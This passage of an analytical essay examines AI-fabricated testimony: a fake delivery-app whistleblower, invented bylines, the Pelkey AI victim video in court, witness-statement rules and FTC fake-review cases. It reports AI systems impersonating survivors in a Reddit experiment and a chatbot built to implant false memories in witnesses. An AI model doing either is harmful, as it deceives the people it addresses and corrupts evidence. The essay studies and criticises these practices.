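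The author said that other reporters had the document too, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton asked whether any colleague could help him understand it. "Not really," the author replied. Newton was now suspicious and uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect the invisible watermark in images made with Google's tools. The check showed that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye, then deleted his account on the messaging app a few hours later. An engineer who had worked for a ride-sharing company then read the document and pointed out mistakes that no insider would make.

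The watermark settled the question partly by luck, because the fabricator had used Google's generator. A badge from a tool that adds no watermark would have passed the same test. Newton's questions about colleagues and a name would have worked whatever tool the fabricator had used, but many genuine whistleblowers would refuse to answer them too. The document deserved less weight than its length suggested, because it came from the author of the post and so wasn't independent evidence. It also matched the post too well. A real technical paper might have confirmed the score, but it would probably not have covered the rest of one angry employee's complaints.

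The evidence that AI wrote the post is weaker than the evidence about the badge. Automated detectors flagged the post as probably AI-written, and readers noticed that its English was much better than the English in the author's replies. The developer was invented even if the author typed every word himself.

### Why the story was plausible

Delivery companies had in fact mistreated their drivers. DoorDash agreed in February 2025 to pay $16.8 million to settle a New York investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers* (2025). Between 2017 and 2019, the company had used customers' tips to cover wages it had already guaranteed. If it had promised a driver $10 for an order and the customer tipped $3, DoorDash paid $7 and the driver still got only $10. About 63,000 workers were eligible for compensation. Uber had once used a secret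 tool called Greyball, which the fake document mentioned by name, to avoid regulators.

Readers who knew this history had reason to start from a higher prior. Suppose that an anonymous confession of this kind has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who knows nothing about the industry and gives the desperation score a 3% chance of being real should raise that to about 8%:

3:97 × 3 = 9:97

A reader who has followed the tipping case might start at 30%, and should end at 56%:

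3:7 × 3 = 9:7

Jones (2026) writes in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that the hoax post succeeded because of a belief, widely held "with good reason", that algorithms secretly cheat people. Better-informed readers are more likely to fall for the hoax, without making any mistake in reasoning. Some news outlets also lent the post credibility.

Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* argues that believing such posts too readily undermines the documented complaints. The next developer who reports a real scoring system will have to explain how he differs from Trowaway_whistleblow, and the company he accuses can cite a well-known hoax. Reporters may also have less time for him. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that the invented developer had taken up time he could have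 spent on real leads.

### Essays, memorials and videos

In August 2025, the trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six news outlets had removed articles by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard, who seems never to have existed. Two of the articles were first-person essays in Business Insider, one about having a first child at 45 and the other about working from home as a parent. Wired had published a feature under the same name, about couples who married in the video game Minecraft.

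The exposure began when Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, a story about a former mining town in Colorado. He could find no sign that the town existed. Wired's editors had become suspicious when she couldn't provide the details they needed to pay her normally. Nobody caught her through the essays about motherhood, because they contained almost nothing an editor could check. Business Insider withdrew them when the author turned out to be fake. The Washington Post reported the next month that Business Insider had taken down 40 essays with suspect bylines.

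A real freelancer with an unusual life may now have to prove that she exists before an editor will read her work. This is a nuisance for most writers, but it is harder for someone who needs a pseudonym because she is writing about a violent husband.

The people who invented Holocaust victims seem to have wanted clicks. In 2025, the Auschwitz museum warned about Facebook pages that posted AI-generated portraits with invented biographies. One showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, supposedly a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died at Auschwitz. The BBC traced many such posts to an international network of people earning money from Facebook's payments for popular content. Most of these posts describe the victim in the third person, so they are not quite first-person testimony, but they affect the same public memory. The museum can look up a name, but the Nazis destroyed most of the camp's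 records, so a missing name doesn't prove that a person never lived.

Other fabricators invent people to discredit a group. In late October 2025, a US federal government shutdown threatened to interrupt food assistance payments. AI videos then spread of supposed recipients, many of them Black women, bragging about living off taxpayers or threatening to steal from shops. Fox News published an article that treated some of the videos as real, then rewrote it and added a correction. Like the Zurich team's Black man, these women appeared to testify against their own group. A viewer who already held the stereotype could mistake the videos for confessions and then be less likely to believe a real mother who said she was struggling to feed her children.

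State propagandists have used invented people in another way. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a Russian-linked website called DC Weekly, describes how the site's operators gave it fictional journalists and filled it with articles copied from elsewhere, often rewritten by AI. Among these they placed more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The rewritten articles made the site look like a working newspaper, so AI helped the propagandists even where it produced nothing false.

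### Two hoaxes from before AI

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl identified only as Nayirah spoke to a group of US congressmen. She said tearfully she had volunteered in a Kuwaiti hospital and had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them on the cold floor to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and several senators cited it before they voted to authorise war. In January 1992, the journalist John R. MacArthur revealed that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had helped arrange her appearance as part of a campaign that cost more than $10 million, most of it from the Kuwaiti government. Investigators found no good evidence that Iraqi soldiers had killed babies in large numbers.

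In 1995, Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, a memoir of a small Jewish boy's life in Nazi camps. It won several prizes. In 1998, the Swiss journalist Daniel Ganzfried reported that Wilkomirski was Bruno Dössekker, who was born Bruno Grosjean in Switzerland and had spent the war there. The historian Stefan Maechler confirmed this from Swiss records. It isn't clear that Dössekker was lying, since he may have come to believe the story.

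Like the fake whistleblower's story, both earlier hoaxes were more believable because of real crimes. Iraqi troops had killed and tortured people in Kuwait, and small children had died in the camps. Both hoaxes also gained credibility from institutions that people had reason to trust. Amnesty International repeated the incubator story and later withdrew its support, and a respected German publisher brought out *Fragments* despite a Swiss journalist's warning about the book. AI had nothing to do with those failures, and it isn't solely to blame for similar ones at Business Insider and Fox News.

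AI has made false testimony much easier to write. Dössekker spent years reading about the Holocaust and working on his memories, whereas a model can produce a survivor's story in seconds. Nayirah's backers needed a girl who would cry in front of congressmen and withhold her surname, but someone who wants only a written account or a short video no longer needs a performer. A live appearance before a committee is still difficult to fake, and a committee could have asked Nayirah for her full name.

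The Zurich accounts show how much AI can increase the volume of false testimony. Dössekker could claim only one childhood, and had to live as its survivor for years. With their software, the researchers could pose as a rape survivor in one thread and a trauma counsellor in another on the same afternoon. Readers of separate threads had no reason to compare the two. An unscrupulous campaign could post as 30 invented survivors in one discussion, where readers might take them for independent witnesses.

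The most important change for journalists is probably that a made-up witness can now produce matching documents. Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found the 18-page report highly credible, because nobody would have spent that long making one just to trick a reporter. Dössekker had no comparable papers from the camps. A woman calling herself Laura Grabowski said she remembered him from there, but she turned out to be an American who had also invented her past. Someone in his position could now generate a transport list and a photograph of two children by a fence.

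That would help him persuade readers and perhaps an editor, but not Maechler, who went to the Swiss archives and found the records of Bruno Grosjean. A convincing picture of a birth certificate doesn't change the register in the town hall, so records that a source couldn't have touched are still as useful as evidence as they were before. Documents that the source hands over have lost much of their value, which is a problem for a refugee whose town hall burned down and who has no other kind of evidence.

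### What the known cases leave out

Almost every fake in the public record is there because somebody caught it. Fifty exposed fabrications in a year would imply a total of 100 if journalists caught half, and 5,000 if they caught one in a hundred. Nobody knows which figure is closer. A rise in reported cases could mean that fabrication is growing, or that more reporters are looking for it.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Trowaway_whistleblow wrote to journalists, and Blanchard gave an editor the name of a town that could be looked up on a map. A fabricator who avoided journalists and checkable details would have been less likely to be caught. MacArthur took 15 months to identify Nayirah, and Ganzfried took about three years to expose *Fragments*, while Newton needed only days. This comparison leaves out any AI hoaxes that will take years to uncover, so it doesn't show that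 AI hoaxes are easier to expose.

The Zurich study is unusual because the researchers listed the fakes they made. They report that no member of the forum raised the concern that AI had written their comments. Reddit did better, removing 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams. If the researchers had stayed silent, the invented survivor's story would probably still be in the forum's history as an ordinary man's account of his youth.

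Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method might help here. Suppose journalists expose 30 invented authors in a year, a platform's software independently flags 40, and 12 names are on both lists. The journalists found 12 of the platform's 40, or 30%. If they found the same share of all invented authors, the total is about

30 × 40 / 12 = 100

Since the two lists contain 58 different names, about 42 fakes escaped both. But this estimate assumes that fakes that fool the journalists are no more likely than others to fool the software. Careless fakes are easier for both to catch, so the true total would probably be higher. A single invented widow who asks for no money and never writes to a reporter might have almost no chance of appearing on either list.

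Case reports also provide little evidence of what readers believed. Some people may have upvoted the whistleblower's post only because they liked the story or disliked delivery companies. Nobody surveyed them before and after Newton's article, or asked whether they would believe the next driver who complained.

The record can also include real witnesses mistaken for fakes. A real employee who writes awkward English, tidies up her post with a chatbot and refuses to give her name would share several of the features that exposed the hoaxer. If a reporter wrongly called her a fake, she could clear herself only by revealing who she was, and she might prefer to let the accusation stand.

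## Speaking for a real person in court and in human rights work

In May 2025, people in an Arizona courtroom watched an AI video of Christopher Pelkey, a real man they knew was dead. Unlike the hoaxers on Reddit and Facebook, his family told the audience that they had made the video with AI. An appeals court still found it too unreliable for a judge to consider, mainly because it presented his sister's words as his own.

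### The Pelkey video

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Pelkey, who was 37, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that a first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were thrown out because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025, a second jury rejected his self-defence claim and convicted him of manslaughter.

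Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, could then make a victim impact statement, in which victims or their relatives tell the judge what a crime has done to them. According to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*, she had spent two years listing things to say and had collected 48 statements from people who knew him, including a schoolteacher and soldiers he had served with. Her own statement was harder because she hadn't forgiven Horcasitas and didn't want to say she had, but she was sure her brother would have forgiven him.

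So she wrote a speech for him. In a few days, her husband and a business partner turned it into a video, using the photograph from his funeral and a recording of Pelkey about four and a half minutes long. They removed the sunglasses from his hat and trimmed his beard, which had confused the software. His laugh was especially hard to recreate.

Ten people spoke for Pelkey at the hearing, and the video came last. The figure in it introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". It thanked the people who had come, told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, said it believed in forgiveness, and ended by saying it was going fishing.

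"I loved that AI," said the judge, Todd Lang. He called the forgiveness genuine and said it fitted the character he had heard about that day. Lang imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. They had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* adds that Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment. The judge let him serve the two terms at the same time, though prosecutors had wanted him to serve one after the other. His lawyer said he would therefore spend less time in prison than the state had requested.

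Some experts saw little wrong at the time. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in legal cases, told NPR that the video's impact was limited because a judge had watched it rather than a jury and the family hadn't submitted it as evidence. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought sincere attempts to represent a dead victim's voice were probably the least objectionable use of AI to make false videos.

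### The appeal

Horcasitas's lawyer hadn't objected to the video at the hearing. This made the appeal harder, because the court would consider only "fundamental error", a mistake serious enough to correct even though nobody objected at the time. Horcasitas argued that a lifelike recreation gave the sister's script an authority it didn't deserve and that this had affected the judge.

The state and Pelkey's family defended the video in separate briefs. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that they said the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing. The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It said the script was consistent with a statement Pelkey himself had once written, which his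 brother read out in court.

Some precedent supported them. In an essay for Reason, *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, the law professor Paul Cassell notes that appeals courts have approved photo montages and even home movies. In 2009, California's Supreme Court allowed an eight-minute video of a murder victim and his family at Disneyland, partly because it was awkwardly shot.

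On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and vacated the sentence. They compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, from *State v. Rose*, a 2013 decision of the state's Supreme Court. Those photographs had come close to being too emotional, but they recorded something that happened. The judges wrote that the AI video showed Pelkey's thoughts as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey that the family had included.

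The judges also thought the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and what he did say. The opening disclosure didn't help, because the figure then called itself "a true representation" of who Pelkey was. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote. In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, a lawyer's summary of the decision, Brown (2026) also treats attribution as the problem that disclosure didn't solve.

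The trial judge's remarks support both sides. He told the family, "you allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it", and the last four words suggest he knew he was hearing their opinion. But he also spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" and remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence, though Pelkey himself hadn't asked for anything. Someone can know that a speech is a reconstruction and still slip into treating it as the person's own words, much as people in some experiments kept relying on a video after learning it was fake.

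The finding on prejudice is less convincing. The appeals judges admitted that they couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it "played a role". Although the avatar forgave the defendant, the legal commentary site Balls & Strikes argues that its generosity helped a family that wanted the maximum sentence to get it, presumably by making Pelkey even more sympathetic. That could be right, but the judge had also heard from ten grieving people and might well have chosen ten and a half years without the video. Still, a new sentencing hearing is a much smaller remedy than a new trial, which makes it easier to accept some doubt about the harm.

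As of early October 2026, the new hearing had no date, and no report of a further appeal or a new sentence has turned up since. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she expected to return to the same judge with the same script and was ready to read it aloud. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." She thinks a soundbite has misrepresented the judge, who by her account spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once. Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks the appeals court quoted refer to the video several times.

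### The same words from his sister

If Wales reads the script herself, the judge will hear the same sentences about friendship and forgiveness, but he will also see that she is telling him what she thinks her brother would have said. She can vouch for thinking so, but not for "I believe in forgiveness" as a statement about herself, because she hasn't forgiven Horcasitas. Her brother can't vouch for it either.

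In Goffman's terms, Wales was the author in both cases. The video made Pelkey look like the principal, the person committed to the words, although he had never seen them. When Wales reads the words herself, she is the principal, and she is making a more modest claim about her brother's character.

Her claim could still be good evidence. She had known him all his life, and a sister's confident opinion is more likely to be right than a stranger's. But the video added nothing to it. Suppose the judge already knows that Wales is sure her brother would have forgiven his killer. She will write a forgiving script whether or not she is right about him, so

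P(forgiving video | she is sure, he would have forgiven) = P(forgiving video | she is sure, he would not have)

The likelihood ratio is 1, so if the video made the judge more confident about Pelkey's forgiveness than Wales's own word would have, the extra confidence came from the face and the voice.

With Wales in front of him, the judge could also ask whether her brother had ever forgiven anyone who badly hurt him. He might consider that nobody, including Wales, knows how being shot would have changed Pelkey's views. Watching the video would not naturally lead him to do either.

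Wales's best argument is that the killing silenced the person with the most to say. "He doesn't get a say," she told NPR. KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) quotes her saying that her goal was "to humanize Chris". That is a fair aim for a victim impact statement, and the photographs and home videos that courts already accept serve it too. But the avatar gave Pelkey's sister a second turn to speak, in his voice, rather than letting him speak. It may have done good in other ways, since making the video helped her grieve and let her son hear something like a goodbye from his uncle, but a family can have those benefits without showing the video to a sentencing judge.

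Wales also told Gault that courts took about 15 years, and several landmark cases, to accept photography. The comparison suggests that judges will become more accepting of avatars as they grow familiar with them. But courts accepted photographs because a camera records what is in front of it, and better software won't reveal what a dead man would have said.

The brother's reading of Pelkey's own statement was almost the reverse of the video. Pelkey had written the words, and everyone in the room could see that his brother was reading them. It is less clear how the court would treat an avatar of Pelkey reading that statement. The words would be correctly attributed to him, but the tone, pauses and laugh would still be someone else's guess.

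A man representing himself before a New York appeals court that same spring made a different mistake. He tried to present his argument through an AI avatar without telling the judges what it was, and they rejected it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The words could be attributed to him because he was alive, stood behind all of them and could have answered questions. The judges would probably have been much less annoyed if he had asked first.

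### Oath and cross-examination

The claims in a victim impact statement are hard to test. Under Arizona law, a victim who addresses the court at sentencing is not a witness, and the defence can't cross-examine her. Courts are much stricter about evidence used to decide whether someone is guilty or liable.

In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, a trial witness normally has to describe what she perceived herself, promise to tell the truth and answer questions from the other side. The US Federal Rules of Evidence require personal knowledge and an oath or affirmation designed to impress the duty of truthfulness on her conscience. She can go to prison for perjury if she deliberately lies about something important. An oath therefore makes lying riskier for the witness. It also makes explicit the responsibility that, according to defenders of the assurance view,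 speakers take on when they ordinarily tell someone something.

Lawyers traditionally list four ways a witness's report can mislead. She may have misperceived or misremembered the event, she may be lying, or her listeners may misunderstand her. Cross-examination lets the other side probe each of these. If the flood survivor told a court that the kitchen door had jammed, a lawyer could ask whether the lights were on, how hard she pushed and which way the door opened. She might reply that it opened inwards and that the water was holding it shut, which would make her story more believable. Or she might realise that she had only assumed it was jammed. An invented survivor would have no memory to consult when answering such questions.

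The trial of Sir Walter Raleigh in 1603 became a famous example of what can happen without such questions. The main evidence that Raleigh had plotted against King James was a written accusation by Lord Cobham, a prisoner in the Tower of London. Raleigh insisted that Cobham had taken the accusation back, and demanded that Cobham accuse him to his face. The judges refused to call Cobham, and the jury convicted Raleigh.

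The US Supreme Court discussed Raleigh at length in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). It held that prosecutors generally can't use an absent witness's testimonial statement against a criminal defendant unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine her. Before this, judges could admit such statements if they seemed reliable. The Court rejected that test because the Constitution guarantees that reliability will be tested by cross-examination. On this reasoning, a prosecutor couldn't get an AI-generated witness's testimony admitted by showing that the model is usually accurate.

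Cross-examination has obvious weaknesses. People are poor at detecting lies, and a sincere but mistaken eyewitness may withstand hours of questions. A skilled lawyer can also make an honest, frightened person look like a liar. Courts have responded by changing how vulnerable witnesses give evidence, while still letting the other side question them. In England, for example, children and people who report sexual offences may testify from behind a screen, and some can record their cross-examination before the trial.

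### Drafting tools and witness statements

In many civil cases in England and Australia, a witness gives her main evidence in a written statement, which she confirms on oath before cross-examination. Lawyers often draft these statements, so the woman whose account a volunteer wrote up from a phone call would not be unusual in having someone else write it. English rules require the statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable.

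Judges worried about polished witness statements long before language models existed. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a dispute over investments, Mr Justice Leggatt described how a witness typically reads documents, goes through several drafts of her statement with a lawyer and rereads it before trial. By then, she may be remembering the statement more than the events. In 2021, England's business courts introduced a practice direction requiring lawyers to avoid influencing a witness's recollection when preparing a trial statement.

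A language model can do similar damage through a harmless-looking edit. Suppose a witness types, "I think the van was going quite fast, but I only saw it at the end." She asks a model to make this clearer and gets, "I saw the van travelling at high speed." The new sentence is more confident and would probably be more persuasive in court. The witness might approve it because she believes the van was going fast. But the court would not know that she saw the van only at the end, and the other side's lawyer might not think to ask.

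A chatbot that interviews witnesses can alter their memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery and then asked some misleading questions. People questioned by a chatbot that reinforced their wrong answers formed about three times as many false memories as a control group. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so the study doesn't show how an ordinary drafting assistant usually affects memory.

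New South Wales has one of the strictest rules on AI in witness evidence. Under its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference. The ban also covers using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each document must disclose that AI did not generate its content. The court's stated reason is that these documents should reflect what the person knows. The ban does not cover tools that only correct spelling or transcribe speech.

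The Civil Justice Council's proposed declaration for England and Wales uses much the same approach. The Supreme Court of Victoria's 2024 guidelines are looser. The court asks for particular caution when people use AI to help prepare affidavits and witness statements, and wants the final document to reflect the witness's own knowledge and words.

The strict rule disadvantages witnesses who write badly or are working in a second language. A company director can pay a solicitor to turn her rambling notes into clear paragraphs, but a cleaner with no lawyer may not use a free chatbot to do the same. A solicitor has professional duties and can explain how the statement came about, but *Gestmin* suggests that lawyers' drafting has often had the same faults. People also can't reliably recognise AI-written text, so the ban is hard to enforce and will mainly restrain those honest enough to obey it.

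Recording the first interview would address much of this concern. If a cleaner dictated her account and kept the recording, the court could compare it with the final statement and check whether the statement left out an "I think". A recording wouldn't satisfy New South Wales's current rule if a model had rephrased her words, but it would address the reason for the rule more directly than a signed declaration does.

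### Protecting a witness who can't show her face

Human rights groups often need to publish a testimony without revealing who gave it. A man who describes torture on camera may put himself and his family in danger. Groups usually blur his face, film him in silhouette or have an actor read his words. These methods can work, but they hide the expressions that help viewers respond to him as a person, and blurred figures can look like suspects.

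The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) used AI to avoid this. Its director, David France, filmed gay men and lesbians escaping from detention and torture in Chechnya. His team replaced the faces of 23 people with those of volunteers, many of them activists in New York. The replacement faces followed the speakers' expressions, and a slight blur at the edges showed viewers who was disguised. One of the men, Maxim Lapunov, later decided to go public, and when he does so in the film, the replacement face dissolves to reveal his own.

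The disguised Lapunov differed from an invented witness because he was a real person and the film-makers knew who he was. Viewers didn't know his name, so they had to trust France, but France could check his story and ask him more questions. International criminal courts do something similar when they distort a witness's face and voice in public broadcasts but let the judges and the defence know who she is.

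WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, published *Using Generative AI for Human Rights Advocacy* as guidance in 2023. WITNESS accepts that AI can help hide identities and visualise testimony when no suitable pictures exist. It asks groups to obtain informed consent, tell audiences clearly what AI has changed, and consider whether the result preserves the dignity of the person it represents. For example, a disguise that gives an African refugee a smooth, vaguely European face might keep her safe but fail to preserve her dignity.

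Meaningful consent takes more than a signed form. A survivor who agrees to a disguise may not realise that an enemy could recognise her from her posture or a detail in her story. She should be able to watch the finished film before anyone else does, just as the flood survivor would have wanted to read the paragraph before it was posted under her name.

### Pictures of refugees and protesters

Witnesses sometimes describe places that photographers could not enter. In 2023, the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn published *Exhibit A-i: The Refugee Account*, a set of AI-generated pictures based on statements by people whom Australia had detained on Nauru and Manus Island, in camps to which journalists had very little access. The project presented the pictures alongside the statements, so a viewer who doubted a picture could check it against a particular person's statement.

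The pictures still include details that nobody reported. If a man says that guards beat him in a tent, an image generator has to fill in how many guards there were, what they wore and how the light fell. Viewers may remember those details as part of his evidence. Some photojournalists disliked the project for this reason and because the pictures imitated the look of their work. Despite its name, the project is easier to defend as an illustration of testimony than as an exhibit.

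Amnesty International had a weaker case for its AI images of the 2021 protests in Colombia. Its Norwegian branch posted them on social media in 2023 to mark two years since the police's violent response. One showed officers dragging away a woman wrapped in a Colombian flag whose stripes were in the wrong order. Amnesty labeled the images as AI-generated and said it wanted to protect protesters from reprisals. It took them down after criticism.

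The danger to protesters was real, and a picture of an invented woman can't lead the police to anyone. But photographers had taken many pictures of the protests, and Amnesty could have blurred the faces or used pictures of people who agreed to appear. The note addressed disclosure but not the complaint that an organisation known for documenting abuses was giving governments an excuse to call its evidence fake. WITNESS warns large groups about this because small local groups with less protection may be harmed by the loss of trust.

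In 2025, a research centre at the United Nations University created two AI avatars that people could talk to, according to 404 Media. Amina was a fictional woman who had fled Sudan and was living in a camp in Chad. Abdalla was a fictional fighter from the Rapid Support Forces, one of the sides in Sudan's civil war. The researchers described the work as an experiment. A paper about it suggested that such avatars might one day help make a case quickly to donors. People who tried the avatars at workshops objected that real refugees can speak for themselves.

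Amina could be useful for training new aid workers, who have to practise asking about violence and loss. It would be cruel to make a real woman relive her escape for every class. Actors already play patients for medical students, who don't treat the actors' symptoms as evidence about a disease. Amina could serve the same purpose as long as nobody used her answers to learn what refugees in Chad need.

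Showing the synthetic witness to donors is much harder to justify. They would ask about life in a real camp and get answers from a character who had never lived there, when an aid worker with a phone and an interpreter could put them in touch with a woman who had. If that woman couldn't safely appear, she could record her own answers, choose a disguise and approve the film. The organisation could then go back to her if donors wanted to hear more.

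## What laws and developers' rules forbid, and what models do

Most of the law on synthetic first-person testimony concerns advertising, and it applies to whoever publishes an account, not to the company whose model wrote it. In the United States, a hotel that made up a guest's account of a flood rescue could face a penalty of up to $53,088, but a charity that made up a flood survivor probably wouldn't break the same rule, because it covers only businesses that sell something. AI developers' own policies forbid much more, but there is little evidence about how often their models refuse to write such accounts.

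### The US rule on reviews and testimonials

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated fake endorsements as deceptive, but its endorsement guides only explain how it interprets a general law. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024, is stronger because it lets courts fine businesses that knowingly break it.

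The rule bars a business from writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether she used the product, or what happened when she did. The business also may not buy such a review, or publish such a testimonial about its own products, if it knew or should have known that the account was false. Because the reviewer's existence is a separate item, a company can break the rule by inventing a customer even if every claim in the review about the product is true.

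The rule covers claims about experiences, not opinions. According to FTC staff guidance, someone who claims to like a product she dislikes does not break the rule, but a professional influencer who claims to have used a product she has never opened can. Ordinary consumers are not liable for what they write, but advertising agencies, public relations firms and brokers who sell fake reviews can be.

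A shop that only hosts its customers' reviews isn't liable for false ones and has no duty to investigate them. If it copies a review into an advertisement, the review becomes a testimonial and the shop loses that protection. Shoppers deceived by a fake review can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on the government.

The staff guidance also says that the rule does not ban AI avatars. A company may have a synthetic presenter describe a real customer's experience, though it could still break the general law on deception if viewers mistook the presenter for the customer. A company may also draft a testimonial for a customer if it has a reasonable basis to think the text accurately describes her experience. So the rule permits roughly what the flood survivor did when she corrected a draft and put her name to it.

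### Enforcement since December 2025

The FTC took almost no public action under the rule for more than a year, then sent warning letters to ten companies on 22 December 2025. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), published as a template with the details left blank, says that staff have reason to believe the recipient has broken the rule and gives the company five business days to describe what it will do in response. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) notes that the recipients' names and alleged offences are not public.

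The letter gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. That figure normally rises with inflation each January, but the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* left it unchanged because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data. If a court counted 1,000 fake reviews as 1,000 violations, the maximum would be about $53 million.

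The first company to settle, TruHeight, paid far less. It sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. In April 2026, the FTC accused it of posting several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees, and of running automated social media profiles that posed as real people and posted software-generated comments. The FTC later finalised an order with a $4 million judgment but suspended most of it because TruHeight and its owners could pay only $750,000. The case also covered false health claims, so the payment wasn't only for the reviews.

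In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which advertised local repair businesses that didn't exist. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the defendants allegedly wrote or bought glowing reviews and added pictures of real people. If so, those people appeared to vouch for repairs they never had from a company that had no technicians.

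The largest settlement involves hiding genuine testimony. On 24 November 2026, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle several allegations, including late deliveries, false claims about cotton and the suppression of bad reviews. Voice of America's *Shein to Pay $100 Million to Settle US FTC Claims* (2026) reports that a judge still has to approve the deal. Shein told the Associated Press that the agreement was not an admission of liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*).

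A shop can mislead people this way without inventing any reviewers. Suppose 100 people review a coat honestly, 60 of them are pleased, and the shop hides 30 of the 40 complaints. Shoppers will see 60 good reviews out of 70, or 86% instead of 60%.

None of these cases centres on reviews written by a language model. Employees and their relatives can evidently still write fake customer reviews in large numbers, and the rule treats those reviews the same as machine-written ones.

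### Rytr and the liability of toolmakers

The FTC had earlier tried to stop Rytr, which ran an AI writing service, from selling a tool for writing testimonials. The service offered 43 kinds of text, from emails to story plots, including "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", and typed in a few words.

The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, announced in September 2024, gives examples of reviews the company's software generated. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the software wrote as a thrilled dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. When the request was about a roof inspection, it wrote as someone who claimed to be "a roofer by trade".

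At least 24 subscribers used the feature to generate more than 10,000 reviews each. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another produced over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive the public, which can itself be an offence. It also argued that the service was unfair because it was likely to cause harm that shoppers couldn't avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. It said the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Rytr settled without a trial. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the final order of December 2024 barred the company from selling any review or testimonial generator for 20 years.

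Consumer groups supported the order. Truth in Advertising (2024) pointed out that users could get a detailed review without entering anything about their own experience. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that fake reviews persist because those responsible, including the platforms that tolerate or assist them, face few consequences.

Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that people could use the tool to draft honest reviews as well as false ones, just as they could use pencils, printers and typewriters. He cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony could sell Betamax video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, even though some buyers would use them to infringe copyright. In his view, a toolmaker is liable only if the tool has no real use except deception, or if the maker knows or has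 reason to know that a customer will use it to deceive. He added that the FTC had not identified any published review generated by Rytr.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews. Rytr offered users up to three versions to compare, which suggests it did not expect them to post the text unread. She thought even an inaccurate draft could help. For example, a dog owner who read in a draft that a shampoo had reduced shedding might remember that her dog was shedding more, and say so in her review.

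Ferguson became chairman after the change of administration in 2025, and that December the commission voted 2–0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissenters' arguments. It concludes that the complaint never described a violation, because it didn't allege that Rytr knew what its customers did with the reviews or that any had appeared online. It also cites President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

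The lack of a published review was a serious gap in the FTC's case. The agency had Rytr's records and could name the towns whose garage-door companies one subscriber had praised, so it should have been able to search for some of the reviews. But it is very hard to explain the number of drafts as honest use. The subscriber with the replica handbags generated more than 1,200 reviews a day for a month, far more than anyone could base on handbags they had owned. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used".

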